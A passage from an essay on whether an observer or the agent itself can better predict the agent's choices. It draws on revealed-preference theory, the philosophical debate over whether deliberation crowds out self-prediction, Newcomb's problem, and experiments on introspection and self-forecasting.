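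Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite record of prices and purchases contains no contradictions of this kind, including those that run through a longer chain of purchases, the shopper could have been maximising a single utility function throughout. He also showed how to construct such a function.

McFadden and Marcel Richter found a similar test for whole populations. Suppose 80% of people choose tea over coffee, 80% choose coffee over cocoa, and 80% choose cocoa over tea. These shares add up to 240%. Anyone with a consistent ranking of the drinks can make at most two of these three choices, so if everyone has such a ranking, the total can't exceed 200%. If each share were 60%, the total would be 180%, which a population with consistent rankings could produce.

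Past choices also let an observer estimate how strong a preference is. Suppose our agent left the umbrella at home when the chance of rain was 0.35, and carried it when the chance was 0.45. Leaving it was worth 6.5 on the first day and 5.5 on the second, so carrying it must be worth between 5.5 and 6.5. The observer can now predict the agent's choice at any forecast below 0.35 or above 0.45, and each choice the agent makes between those forecasts narrows the estimate further. The observer who thought carrying was worth 8 would have expected the agent to carry the umbrella at 0.35, and would have discovered the mistake when the agent left it at home.

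McFadden's lecture describes a study by Kenneth Train of 962 fishing trips that 238 anglers made to 59 river sites in Montana. The estimates implied that some anglers are attracted to sites with campgrounds while others avoid them. Anglers also differ over sites with many access points, which are convenient but crowded. To an observer who sees only one trip, these tastes are part of e. The anglers made about four trips each on average, and an observer who saw all four could begin to infer each angler's tastes.

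### When the agent's beliefs are unknown too

The umbrella estimate works only if the observer knows what the agent believes about the weather. Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, shows that if an observer knows neither the agent's utilities nor its beliefs, any sequence of actions could be the behaviour of an agent maximising expected utility.

His proof starts from an umbrella example. Suppose someone carries an umbrella on some days and leaves it on others, with no apparent relation to the weather. Suppose also that their utility is 1 if they carry it in the rain or leave it in the sunshine, and 0 otherwise, and that they believe the chance of rain is 3/4 on the days they carry it and 1/4 on the days they leave it. Every choice then maximises expected utility. The observer has derived the beliefs from the actions, and can do the same for any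 other sequence of choices.

Such an explanation is useless for prediction, because the observer can't fill in tomorrow's belief until it has seen tomorrow's action.

Zambrano finds that the observer needs a fair amount of further knowledge to rule out any behaviour at all. Suppose the observer knows only that the agent thinks the order of wet and dry days carries no information. The agent's belief may then settle at a value where the two acts tie, which makes either act rational. If the observer also knows that the agent started with an open mind about how often it rains and learns the frequency from experience, some behaviour will be impossible to explain as rational unless the agent's utilities for getting wet or carrying an umbrella depend on that frequency.

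Observers usually know something about an agent's beliefs. The economist Charles Manski has studied what researchers can infer from choices if they specify a range of expectations that people might plausibly hold. In our example, suppose the agent's credence in rain is always within 0.05 of the forecast. From the two mornings, the observer can then infer only that carrying the umbrella is worth between 5 and 7 to the agent. The observer has to be more cautious, but can still predict the choice on most days.

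De Oliveira and Lamba (2019), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, consider an observer who knows the agent's utilities exactly but doesn't know what information it has received. In one of their examples, a chief executive can invest in a project that needs two payments of 1 and returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. She makes the first payment and then pulls out, losing 1. Her choices can be rational even though they look incompetent, since she would have done better never to invest, whatever the conditions. If she thought there was a 60% chance of good conditions and expected to find out before the second payment, investing at first had an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, and pulling out was right once she heard bad news.

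De Oliveira and Lamba show that such an observer can still rule out some choices. Suppose a firm can bet on one of two technologies, earning 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if it picks the wrong one. It can also wait for more information, but waiting reduces its earnings to a fraction δ of those amounts. Waiting can therefore earn at most 5δ, while tossing a coin and betting immediately earns 4 on average, so no information could justify waiting if δ is below 0.8. More generally, they show that an observer can exclude a sequence of actions only when some alternative plan would have served the agent better when it took that sequence, and no worse when it took any other, whatever it had learned.

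Having the same information as the executive would help this observer a great deal. If it had seen the bad news when she did, and had known how seriously she took the news, the observer could have predicted that she would pull out.

### Goals, errors and habits

The discussion so far assumes that the agent is rational. An observer who drops that assumption must also infer how well the agent pursues its goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into actions. They show that the same behaviour always fits many different goal-planner pairs.

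Someone who always leaves the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is low may want to be comfortable and be good at achieving it. They may instead want to be uncomfortable and be reliably bad at achieving that, or they may have no goal and just behave this way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the stranger explanations can be as simple as the sensible one, or simpler, so an observer can't rule them out for being complicated. On their view, the observer has to bring in assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which it can't get from behaviour alone.

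This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help the agent, because they need to know whether it is making a mistake. It matters much less for prediction, because all of the pairs produce the same behaviour in every situation. An observer who knew that behaviour in full could predict the agent perfectly without knowing its goals.

A real observer has seen the agent in only some situations, though, and explanations that fit those situations equally well can lead to different predictions in new ones, as they did with Garfield and his refrigerator. Suppose three people all begin to carry an umbrella when the official chance of rain reaches 0.4. The first trusts the forecast and values carrying an umbrella at 6. The second thinks forecasters exaggerate, so he halves each forecast, and he values carrying an umbrella at 8. The third adds 0.1 to each forecast to be safe and values carrying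 an umbrella at 5. As long as all three rely on the official forecast, an observer can't tell them apart, but doesn't need to in order to predict their choices.

Then one morning each of them hears from a friend they trust completely that the chance of rain is 0.3. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 7 to all three. The first and third leave it at home as usual, but the second takes it. An observer who had noted only that all three wait for a 0.4 chance of rain before taking an umbrella would wrongly predict that the second person would leave it.

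The BART forecast shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. Transport planners at the time relied on "gravity models", which estimate the traffic between two districts from their size and the travel time between them. McFadden thought these useful for tracking existing traffic, but they don't explain why people choose one way of travelling over another, so they are little help in predicting the use of a new railway. The official forecast of 15% was based very loosely on such a model, with what McFadden called "a dollop of BART boosterism". His own account of commuters' preferences was wrong in places but still produced a much better forecast. This is only one case, and luck played a part, but it suggests even a partly mistaken explanation can help when the situation is new.

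### What a complete record would leave out

An observer with a complete record of the agent's past choices and the circumstances of each could learn most of the stable part of e, including habits the agent had never noticed. If e were entirely stable, the observer could predict a familiar choice as well as the agent could.

But the observer could learn little from the record about preferences that no choice had yet tested. A commuter's trips before BART opened show how they trade time against money, but not whether they will mind travelling through a tunnel under San Francisco Bay. The commuter may not know this either until the first journey.

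The record would also leave out whatever has changed since the agent's last choice. The commuter may have woken up with a sore knee, begun to doubt the timetable, or decided last night to give up driving. If e changes like this every morning, even ten thousand mornings of data would leave an observer at 73% in the earlier example. The commuter may know all three by breakfast. An observer could learn them by asking, if the commuter answers honestly and isn't mistaken about themselves.

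## Can an agent predict a choice it is still making?

Asking the commuter helps only if the commuter has an answer. At breakfast, the commuter may know all about the sore knee and the doubtful timetable and still not have decided between the train and the car. Some philosophers think that a person who is still making a choice can't rationally have any credence, or degree of belief, about what they will choose. Isaac Levi summed this up as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

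If Levi was right, the observer has an advantage even over a commuter who knows everything the observer knows and more. The observer can give the train a probability of 0.7, but the commuter can't give it any probability until the choice is over.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes a weak thesis, that an agent can't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1 while it is choosing among them, from a strong thesis, that it can't give them any probability at all. Both concern only the choice the agent is making now, and Levi saw no problem with someone predicting at breakfast what they will order for lunch.

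### The betting argument

A common way to measure people's credences is to look at the bets they will accept. Someone who would pay up to 45 for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains has a credence of 0.45 in rain. Frank Ramsey, who developed this approach in 1926, thought that people bet all the time, as when they go to the station and so bet that a train will run.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that the method fails when the bet is on the agent's own choice. Suppose A is worth 10 to the agent and B is worth 9, so it would normally do A. Someone offers it a ticket that pays 2 if it does B. If the agent buys the ticket at price p and does B, it gets 9 + 2 − p = 11 − p. If it refuses the ticket and does A, it gets 10. It should therefore buy the ticket at any price below 1 and then do B.

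If this price measured a credence, the agent would assign B a probability of 1/2. But the agent did not intend to do B before being offered the ticket. The price of 1 is just the prize of 2 minus the 1 that the agent loses by switching from A to B. A different prize would therefore yield a different supposed credence.

| Prize if the agent does B | Highest price the agent will pay | Price divided by prize |
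|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |

Raising the prize on a ticket for rain doesn't make anyone more confident that it will rain. The agent would also pay up to 2 for a ticket that pays 2 if it does A, because it prefers A anyway. That price implies a credence of 1 in A. Together with the 0.5 for B, this gives two incompatible acts a total probability of 1.5, when it can be at most 1.

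Liu and Price (2019) show in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that Ramsey's own model has the same limitation. A bet on an agent's present choice only adds a prize to one of its options, so the agent's response may reveal what it wants, but not how likely it thought it was to choose that option.

Rabinowicz points out that Spohn's argument assumes something about the agent. Buying a ticket on B isn't the same as deciding to do B, and an agent in the habit of doing A might buy the ticket and then do A all the same. If q is its credence that it will do B once it has the ticket, buying the ticket that pays 2 is worth

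q(11 − p) + (1 − q)(10 − p) = 10 − p + q

This is more than 10 only if p is below q. So the highest price the agent will pay is q, which is a credence after all. Spohn's price of 1 is the special case in which the agent is certain that it will act rationally once it has the ticket.

But q measures how likely the agent thinks B is if it holds a ticket on B, and the question was how likely it thought B was before anyone offered it a ticket. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, treat this as a general obstacle to inferring credences from bets.

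If the agent were choosing tomorrow, it could buy a ticket now and immediately forget about it. The forgotten ticket would give it no motive to do B, so the price would reflect its credence. This doesn't work for a choice the agent is making now, because there is no time to forget.

For present choices, Rabinowicz suggests instead that the agent agree to a price for the ticket before the other party decides whether the agent must buy or sell it. Buying would give the agent a reason to do B and selling would give it a reason not to, so an agent with no idea whether it will have to buy or sell gains no new motive. If its credence in B is 0.1 and the ticket pays 2, it expects to break even at a price of 0.2, whether it buys or sells. At a price of 0.5, it would expect to lose 0.3 if it had to buy. An agent that judges each price by the worse of the two expected results will therefore accept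 only a price of 0.2, which reveals its credence of 0.1.

Rabinowicz admits that this would rarely work in practice, because an agent with any idea which side it will have to take gains a motive to do B or avoid it. The result also depends on the agent's rule for choosing under such uncertainty, and an agent following Levi's own rule would reject the arrangement.

Rabinowicz accepts that an agent has no stable betting rate for the options it is choosing among, but he denies that it therefore has no credence about which one it will choose. This seems right, because a bet may change the credence it is meant to measure, just as a thermometer may heat the water it is measuring. The thermometer's false reading would not show that the water had no temperature.

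### Levi's argument from certainty

Levi's argument starts from the ticket on A. With a prize of 2 and a price of p, the agent has four options.

| | With the ticket | Without the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Do A | 12 − p | 10 |
| Do B | 9 − p | 9 |

At any price below 2, the agent does best to buy the ticket and do A. If its credence that it will do A is the highest price it would pay divided by the prize, it must be certain that it will do A. But Levi also held the weak thesis, on which an agent that is certain it won't do something no longer has it as an option. That leaves A as the only option. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so a rule to pick the best option would never rule anything out. Levi concluded that an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to its own options.

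Rabinowicz replies that people may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate without being sure of swerving. Similarly, an agent that isn't sure it will do A shouldn't pay nearly 2 for the ticket.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answered that buying the ticket and doing A is a single option under the agent's control, so there is no doubt that an agent who takes this option will do A. An agent that considers buying the ticket separately and wonders whether it will then do A has stopped deliberating about A.

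Levi also accepted in this reply that an agent could have credences about its options without contradicting itself. He claimed only that the agent couldn't use them to decide what to do, which made them a "useless epiphenomenon". Spohn had said much the same. The umbrella agent compares 7 with 6, and it can work out both numbers without the probability that it will leave the umbrella at home.

### Do these credences have a use?

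Rabinowicz sees no reason why a credence should disappear just because it has no use. Last night the commuter may have had good evidence that they would probably take the train. They still remember that evidence at breakfast, and starting to deliberate has given them no reason to doubt it.

He also thinks such credences can be useful. An agent that thinks it is very unlikely to choose an unattractive option can save time by giving that option little thought. In some decisions, the credence also affects which option looks best. In a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper described in 1978, a man in Damascus can stay there or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will be in and is waiting there. As the man leans towards Aleppo, he grows more confident that Death is there, which gives him a reason to stay, and leaning towards staying likewise gives him a reason to flee. His predicament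 is hard to describe without giving him a changing estimate of what he will do.

Spohn replied to Rabinowicz that decision theory isn't meant to describe the process of deliberation. The philosopher James Joyce has modelled that process in detail. In his model, an agent's partly formed intentions are a kind of belief about what it will do, and the agent revises them step by step until it reaches a decision. Joyce presents this as a rejection of Levi's view.

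But Joyce also holds that an agent may ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do while deliberating, and that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should." Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about whether to call a half-formed intention a belief. That seems a fair description of their dispute, although the case of the man in Damascus shows that the evidence can be relevant. How likely he is to go to Aleppo is evidence about where Death is, even though it isn't itself a reason for or against going.

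Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that giving up these credences would have serious drawbacks. Someone may have a credence of 1/2 that they will choose red wine at dinner. If the strong thesis is right, they lose this credence when they begin to deliberate and gain a new one when they finish. On the standard Bayesian view, credences change only in response to evidence, and starting to deliberate isn't evidence about which wine they will choose.

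An agent that could have no credences about its current choice would also have to give up some credences about other things. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. His credence that she will worry should then equal his credence that he will go, so he could not keep one without the other.

His most important objection for comparing agents with observers is that the thesis seems to put the observer in a better position to predict the agent's choice than the agent itself. The agent usually has better evidence about its choice, because it is also aware of its own inclinations, so it would be strange if only the observer could predict it.

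Hájek also imagines someone who reads a detailed description of a person facing a choice, predicts what that person will do, and then discovers that they are the person described. The strong thesis implies that if they are now deliberating about that choice, they must abandon their prediction when they learn this additional fact.

### "Will I?" and "shall I?"

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, respond that gaps in a person's credences are not unusual. They imagine a detective, Marple, who is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something new, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. During that time, it would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, but she hasn't reached a new figure either. Someone deliberating about what to do may be in a similar position.

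This might only mean that people can't attend to two things at once. Liu and Price picture a machine that makes random choices by unplugging its own processor and tossing it like a coin. The machine can't estimate the outcome during the toss, because it needs the processor to make estimates. A machine with a separate coin could toss it and estimate the outcome at the same time.

Their main argument, which doesn't depend on limited attention, starts from an idea about belief that Roy Edgley called transparency and Richard Moran later developed. If you ask someone whether they believe it is raining, they answer this question about their own mind by looking out of the window to see whether it is. They don't search their memory for signs of what they believe, as they might if you asked what they believed last Tuesday.

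Moran thinks the same is true of action. People normally answer "What am I going to do now?" by working out what there is most reason to do and deciding on that basis.

Liu and Price illustrate this with a landlady who asks a guest at breakfast each day whether they will have toast, and whether they expect to order it tomorrow. After a week of wrong forecasts, the exasperated landlady instead asks whether the guest will have toast, and whether they expect to order it today. The guest can try to predict tomorrow's order, but they are still deciding today's, so the landlady's two questions are now in effect the same.

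This would explain how an agent could have better evidence than the observer and still have no forecast. While the agent is deciding what to do, it thinks about the merits of toast rather than the evidence about itself. The landlady isn't deciding whether the guest will have toast, so she can predict the choice from the guest's habits.

Liu and Price accept that the agent might remember an earlier credence or carry a phone that predicts its choices. They reply that the phone isn't part of the agent in the relevant sense, because it doesn't share responsibility for the decision. They also accept that the thesis is false if we use words like "agent" and "credence" more broadly.

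Transparency describes well what people do while they are absorbed in a choice, but they can still stop to consider the evidence. In a comment that Rabinowicz quotes, the philosopher Howard Sobel points out that if someone interrupted our deliberations to ask what we thought we would do, we could wonder about it with them, and would find that we already had an opinion. The guest could think, "I've ordered toast on five of the last six days, so probably yes," and then go back to deciding. For that moment, the guest is an unusually well-informed observer of their own behaviour.

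### Knowing an act by deciding on it

An agent can also learn what it will do by making up its mind, a method no observer has. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives a well-known example of the difference. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record, but if the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in what he did.

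Anscombe called this kind of knowledge practical knowledge. Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued in 1958 that a person who decides to do something becomes certain of it without relying on evidence. In their view, people who claim to know what they will do from their past behaviour alone are treating the act as something they can't help.

David Velleman says that an agent making a choice has "epistemic freedom". If a commuter has taken the train on 70% of mornings, an observer who has only this record can't reasonably be sure that the commuter will drive today. But the commuter can justifiably conclude "I'll drive", because reaching that conclusion leads them to drive, which makes it true. The commuter could justifiably reach any of several incompatible conclusions in this way, and the evidence doesn't require any one of them. Ramsey had drawn a similar distinction between trying to discover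 whether something is true and having the power to make it true.

This freedom covers only what the agent controls. The commuter can't make the train run on time by concluding that it will. The freedom also doesn't let an undecided agent foresee its decision, because a commuter who says "I'll drive" has already decided.

In a draft from April 2026, Hieronymi argues that people can be certain what they will decide and still have to make the decision, because "will I?" and "shall I?" call for different kinds of reasons. For example, evidence about a person's character helps predict whether they will adopt a child, while the good that adoption would do is relevant to whether they should.

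Hieronymi concedes that someone who tries to predict their decision by going through the reasons for it may end up making it. She therefore considers a person who relies on a close friend's judgement instead. The friend is confident that this person will adopt a child, so the person now expects to adopt. But they haven't decided, because they don't yet see the reasons as the friend says they will. As they gradually come round to the idea, they don't need to forget the prediction. If anything, they have more reason to trust the friend.

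Levi would object that someone who is certain to adopt no longer has the option of refusing. Hieronymi answers that a choice is open if the outcome depends on what the person decides, which is compatible with certainty. She contrasts such a choice with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does. That outcome is uncertain, but the patient has nothing to decide. Her argument is persuasive against the weak thesis. It also reverses the usual picture of who learns from whom, because the observer makes the better forecast and the agent accepts it.

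### Resolutions that people often break

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova criticises Hájek for concentrating on easy choices, such as which wine to drink. She thinks self-prediction becomes a problem when an act is hard to carry through. Her main example, taken from Berislav Marušić, is a woman who is thinking of training for a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing that she will succeed goes against the evidence, but if she believes that she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

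Vavova compares the woman with a runner who never breaks a resolution but has to enter a lottery for a place, with a 30% chance of winning. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But Vavova thinks the woman would be mistaken to treat her own chances as a lottery. Whether she keeps training is up to her, and she might give up because she sees it as a matter of luck.

Vavova concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction rather than crowding it out. The woman shouldn't ignore her record, because it is evidence that the training will be difficult and that she may need help. But she may be entitled to treat it differently than the bookmaker does. Vavova tentatively suggests that the woman's credence in failure could be lower than the chance her record indicates, or that she could regard the record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds.

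The suggested lower credence in failure would make the woman's forecasts less accurate. If she puts her chance of success at 0.6 each time and still succeeds 30% of the time, her average Brier score is 0.30, which is worse than the 0.21 of a bookmaker who says 0.3. Her confidence would be justified only if it made her more likely to succeed. Vavova allows that the woman could set her decision aside and bet on herself as the bookmaker would, but objects that the woman would then be treating herself as a stranger. Betting that way would still improve her score.

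People also use predictions about their later choices when deciding what to do now. In a case Hieronymi discusses, Professor Procrastinate expects that he won't get round to writing a review, so he does best to decline it. Stephen White argues in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) against completely banning such reasoning, though he thinks it needs limits. In one of White's examples, which Hieronymi quotes, Pierre expects to give away a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now to impress people. White objects that Pierre is using his own disloyalty as an opportunity. It would be different if Pierre told the secret now because he expected to do more harm by letting it slip later.

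### Who is better placed before the decision?

On the strong thesis, only the observer makes a forecast. We can't score the undecided agent by assigning it a probability of 1/2, because that would also be a credence, and on this thesis the agent has none about its choice while it is undecided. The agent can only decide and then announce what it will do.

If Hájek and Rabinowicz are right, the agent can make a forecast too, and often a better one. For example, if a commuter takes the train on 70% of mornings, an observer who forecasts a 0.7 probability of the train every day has an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). If the commuter wakes up leaning towards the train on three mornings in four and towards the car on the fourth, and follows these inclinations nine times in ten, they still take the train on 70% of mornings. But a commuter who forecasts 0.9 when leaning towards the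 train and 0.1 when leaning towards the car has an average score of 0.09.

Levi might call this leaning an unfinished intention rather than a credence, but it improves the forecast either way. The observer can get the same benefit by asking the commuter which way they are leaning. So the agent's advantage before the decision comes from facts about itself that it happens to notice first. Experiments would need to test whether real people notice these facts and weigh them correctly.

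The observer can collect more evidence, but it can't settle the choice by thinking about it, as the agent can. Once the commuter has decided, the observer still has to wait for the commuter to speak or pick up the car keys to learn the decision. Even with full symmetry, the observer may have only a forecast of the decision when the agent first knows it.

### Newcomb's problem and the tickle defence

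One test of whether an agent knows as much about its coming choice as a predictor does is whether the choice would be news to the agent. This question is central to one response to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the problem, an agent sees a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and can take either the closed box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

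Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent does it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent can expect $990,000 from taking only the closed box and $11,000 from taking both. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so taking both boxes always gives the agent $1,000 more.

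Ellery Eells used the tickle defence to argue that evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes. The predictor presumably succeeds by detecting something that causes the agent's choice, such as its beliefs and desires. If the agent can detect the same thing in itself, as one might feel a tickle before a sneeze, its choice gives it no further evidence about the money. If m is the probability of the million given the tickle, taking only the closed box is worth m × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth m × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

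In Eells's version, as Rabinowicz describes it, the agent begins by leaning towards taking only the closed box, because that choice would be a sign that the million is there. As the agent notices its own leaning, it gradually gains that evidence before it acts, so actually making the choice would add less and less.

This requires the agent to have credences about its choice while it is still making it, which Levi thinks an agent shouldn't have. He rejects Newcomb's problem for the same reason. The predictor's record gives the probability of each choice, given each prediction. To work out the probability of each prediction, given each choice, the agent also needs a probability for each prediction. If it thinks there is an even chance that the predictor expected it to take only the closed box, it must give that choice a probability of 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5.

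The main objection to the tickle defence is that the agent may not know itself well enough. The predictor might rely on a brain scan, or on a habit the agent has never noticed, such as Garfield's habit of opening the refrigerator on the left. David Lewis accepted in 1981 that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if being fully rational includes knowing one's own mind. But he thought decision theory should also apply to agents who lack this self-knowledge. Their choice can still give them evidence about what is in the box, because the predictor has detected something about them that they haven't.

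## Who predicts better in experiments, the one who chooses or someone else?

A commuter who notices that they are inclined to drive can predict that morning's trip better than an observer who knows only the commuter's past trips, as long as the commuter gives that inclination the right weight. To test whether real people manage this, psychologists typically ask a person and somebody else to predict or explain the person's behaviour, then compare both answers with what happened.

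If the person choosing predicts better, they may have privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that no outside observer has. But they may also just have observed themselves more. A guest has been at every breakfast they ever ate, so they would know more about their habits than their landlady does, even if they had learned them only by watching themselves. Giving the landlady the same record could remove that advantage, but it wouldn't remove one that came from privileged access. The results are therefore hard to interpret unless we know what the experimenters told the observer.

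### Explaining a choice already made

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) argued that people know surprisingly little about the causes of their own behaviour. In one study they describe, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked. Like Garfield between his two refrigerators, the shoppers had broken a tie with a habit they hadn't noticed.

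That study had no observers, but other studies did. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. Their participants insisted that the other people hadn't influenced them. Latané and Darley then described the experiments in detail to new people, who predicted that the presence of others wouldn't affect their own behavior or anyone else's.

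Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had relied on the same common-sense theories about behaviour. Their example is someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. In their view, he has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties in general, then checked that his worst enemies weren't at this one. They think his only advantage over an observer is knowing who his enemies are.

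Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by asking women to read a long job application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the reader expected to meet. The readers made four judgements about the applicant and said how each detail had affected each judgement. The observers, who never saw the application, answered short questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew the person was attractive.

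The experimenters measured the true effect of each detail by comparing readers who had seen it with readers who hadn't. They then calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1. At 1, two sets of figures rise and fall together exactly, and at 0 they have no linear relationship.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with true effects |
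|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The observers' guesses about intelligence correlated 0.98 with the true effects, so they did as well as the readers without having read anything. On the other three judgements, both groups did badly. Nisbett and Wilson thought people were right about intelligence because their culture teaches them what should count as a sign of it.

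This experiment is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Each correlation is based on only five pairs of averages, and averages can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee made half of the readers like the applicant more and half like her less by the same amount, and every reader knew how it had affected her own judgment. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, and an observer could match them by guessing that the coffee had no effect. In 1978, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected to the statistics, reanalysed the experiment and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they had guessed the effects no better than their participants.

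*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study doesn't test introspection about decision-making, because it tests whether shoppers know what caused their decision process, not whether they know what the process was like. A shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing why the last pair looked better. This argument may defend introspection, but it doesn't help the shopper predict her choice, and an observer who knew about the position effect could predict it better than she could.

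Participants did much better in five studies with 1,144 people. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had "deciders" make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a movie's plot. The deciders then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices, and correlated each person's reported weights with these estimates. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies. Many people had considered only one attribute, which made their weights easy to report, but the averages fell only slightly without these people, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

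Each observer in these studies saw all of one decider's choices and earned money for accurately describing how that person had made them, but the deciders were still more accurate. Morris and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection. It is much better evidence than the earlier studies, because the observers had the full record of choices.

But the researchers had calculated the "actual" weights from those same choices. An observer with their software would have got every weight right, so the observers had enough information but no way to calculate the weights from it. The deciders could have drawn on their memory of how they had just chosen, or on years of knowing what they like in a home. The result shows that people can know something about their choices that others find hard to work out, even when the others have enough information to do so.

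### Predicting one's own generosity

For *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Epley and Dunning asked Cornell University students about an upcoming charity sale of daffodils. 83% predicted they would buy at least one flower, while the students expected, on average, that 56% of their fellow students would. After the sale, 43% said they had bought one.

The students were also the observers, and the experimenters told them nothing about the individuals they were predicting. Their forecast for other people was still more accurate than their forecast for themselves. At least 40% of the students must have been wrong about themselves, so if we treat each student's answer as a probability of 1 or 0, their average Brier score was at least 0.40. An observer who gave every student a 0.56 probability of buying would have done better, with a score of 0.26.

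In another of their studies, students imagined receiving $5 for taking part in an experiment and being able to give some of it to charity. They predicted that they would give $2.44 on average and that others would give $1.83. People who actually faced the choice gave $1.53. When students learned what some of these people had given, they adjusted their predictions for others but hardly changed their predictions for themselves. They seem to have thought that other people's behaviour was a poor guide to their own.

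Researchers who have run such studies concluded in The Psychologist (2014) that people are "much better social psychologists than self-psychologists". This fairly describes how people predict averages, but someone who is too optimistic about themselves may still know something the observer doesn't. Suppose every student who bought a daffodil had predicted that they would. Then about 52% of those who said yes would have bought one, and none of those who said no. An observer who knew these rates and asked each student for a prediction could reduce the Brier score to 0.21. The observer would be using the students' self-knowledge and correcting for their optimism.

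In experiments published in 2006, Epley and Dunning found that people's predictions about themselves were more biased than other people's predictions about them, but better distinguished those who would act from those who wouldn't. Which predictions were more accurate therefore depended on how the researchers measured accuracy.

The bias also varies between cultures. Emily Balcetis, Dunning and Richard Miller reported in 2008 that people from more collectivist cultures predicted their own generosity more accurately than people from individualist ones, so predicting oneself doesn't inevitably produce the bias.

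### How wrong can an honest intention be?

Someone who knows their own preferences perfectly may say they will buy a daffodil, then catch flu on the day of the sale and not buy one. In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1989; journal article 1990), Charles Manski worked out how far the intentions of perfectly rational people can differ from what they later do. He calls this a "best-case" analysis because it assumes that people predict as well as their information allows.

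Let s be everything the person knows when a survey asks about their intentions, and let z be whatever happens between the survey and the choice. Write y = 1 if the person does the act and y = 0 if they don't. The act depends on both s and z, so the best the person can know at the time of the survey is the probability P(y = 1 | s). If the survey allows only "yes" or "no" and both kinds of error are equally bad, the person should say yes when this probability is above 1/2 and no when it is below. A researcher who hears the answer therefore learns only that

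P(y = 1 | no) ≤ 1/2 ≤ P(y = 1 | yes)

If a share Y of a large population says yes, the share who will act can lie anywhere between Y/2 and Y/2 + 1/2. It is Y/2 if everyone who said yes has a 1/2 probability of acting and everyone who said no has a probability of 0. It is Y/2 + 1/2 if those probabilities are 1 and 1/2. The limits are 1/2 apart whatever the value of Y. In Manski's example, everyone has a probability of 0.51, so everyone says yes but only 51% act, even though nobody has made a mistake.

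This changes how we can interpret the daffodil study. If 83% of perfectly rational students say they will buy a flower, the share who do can be anywhere from 41.5% to 91.5%, and the actual figure of 43% is just inside that range. The students might have known themselves perfectly if nearly all the buyers had said yes and those who said yes had been only slightly more likely than not to buy. That would be quite a coincidence, but the percentages alone don't rule it out. The charity donations are harder to explain this way, because people who honestly reported their average expectation wouldn't typically overestimate their donations by about 60%.

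Manski checked his limits against an American survey of people who had left high school in 1972, which asked them in autumn 1973 what they expected to be doing in October 1974. Of the 7,143 men who expected to be working, 80% were, and of the 2,546 who didn't expect to be, 42% were. Both figures are compatible with perfect self-knowledge. But only 16% of the men who expected to take vocational courses did so, when perfect self-knowledge would require at least half. In a different survey, 41% of the women who intended to have their next child within two years did so, which is also below half.

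The limits apply only if no single event affects nearly everyone at once. A recession in 1974 could have made many accurate forecasts look wrong, but Manski couldn't think of an event that would have kept so many people out of vocational courses.
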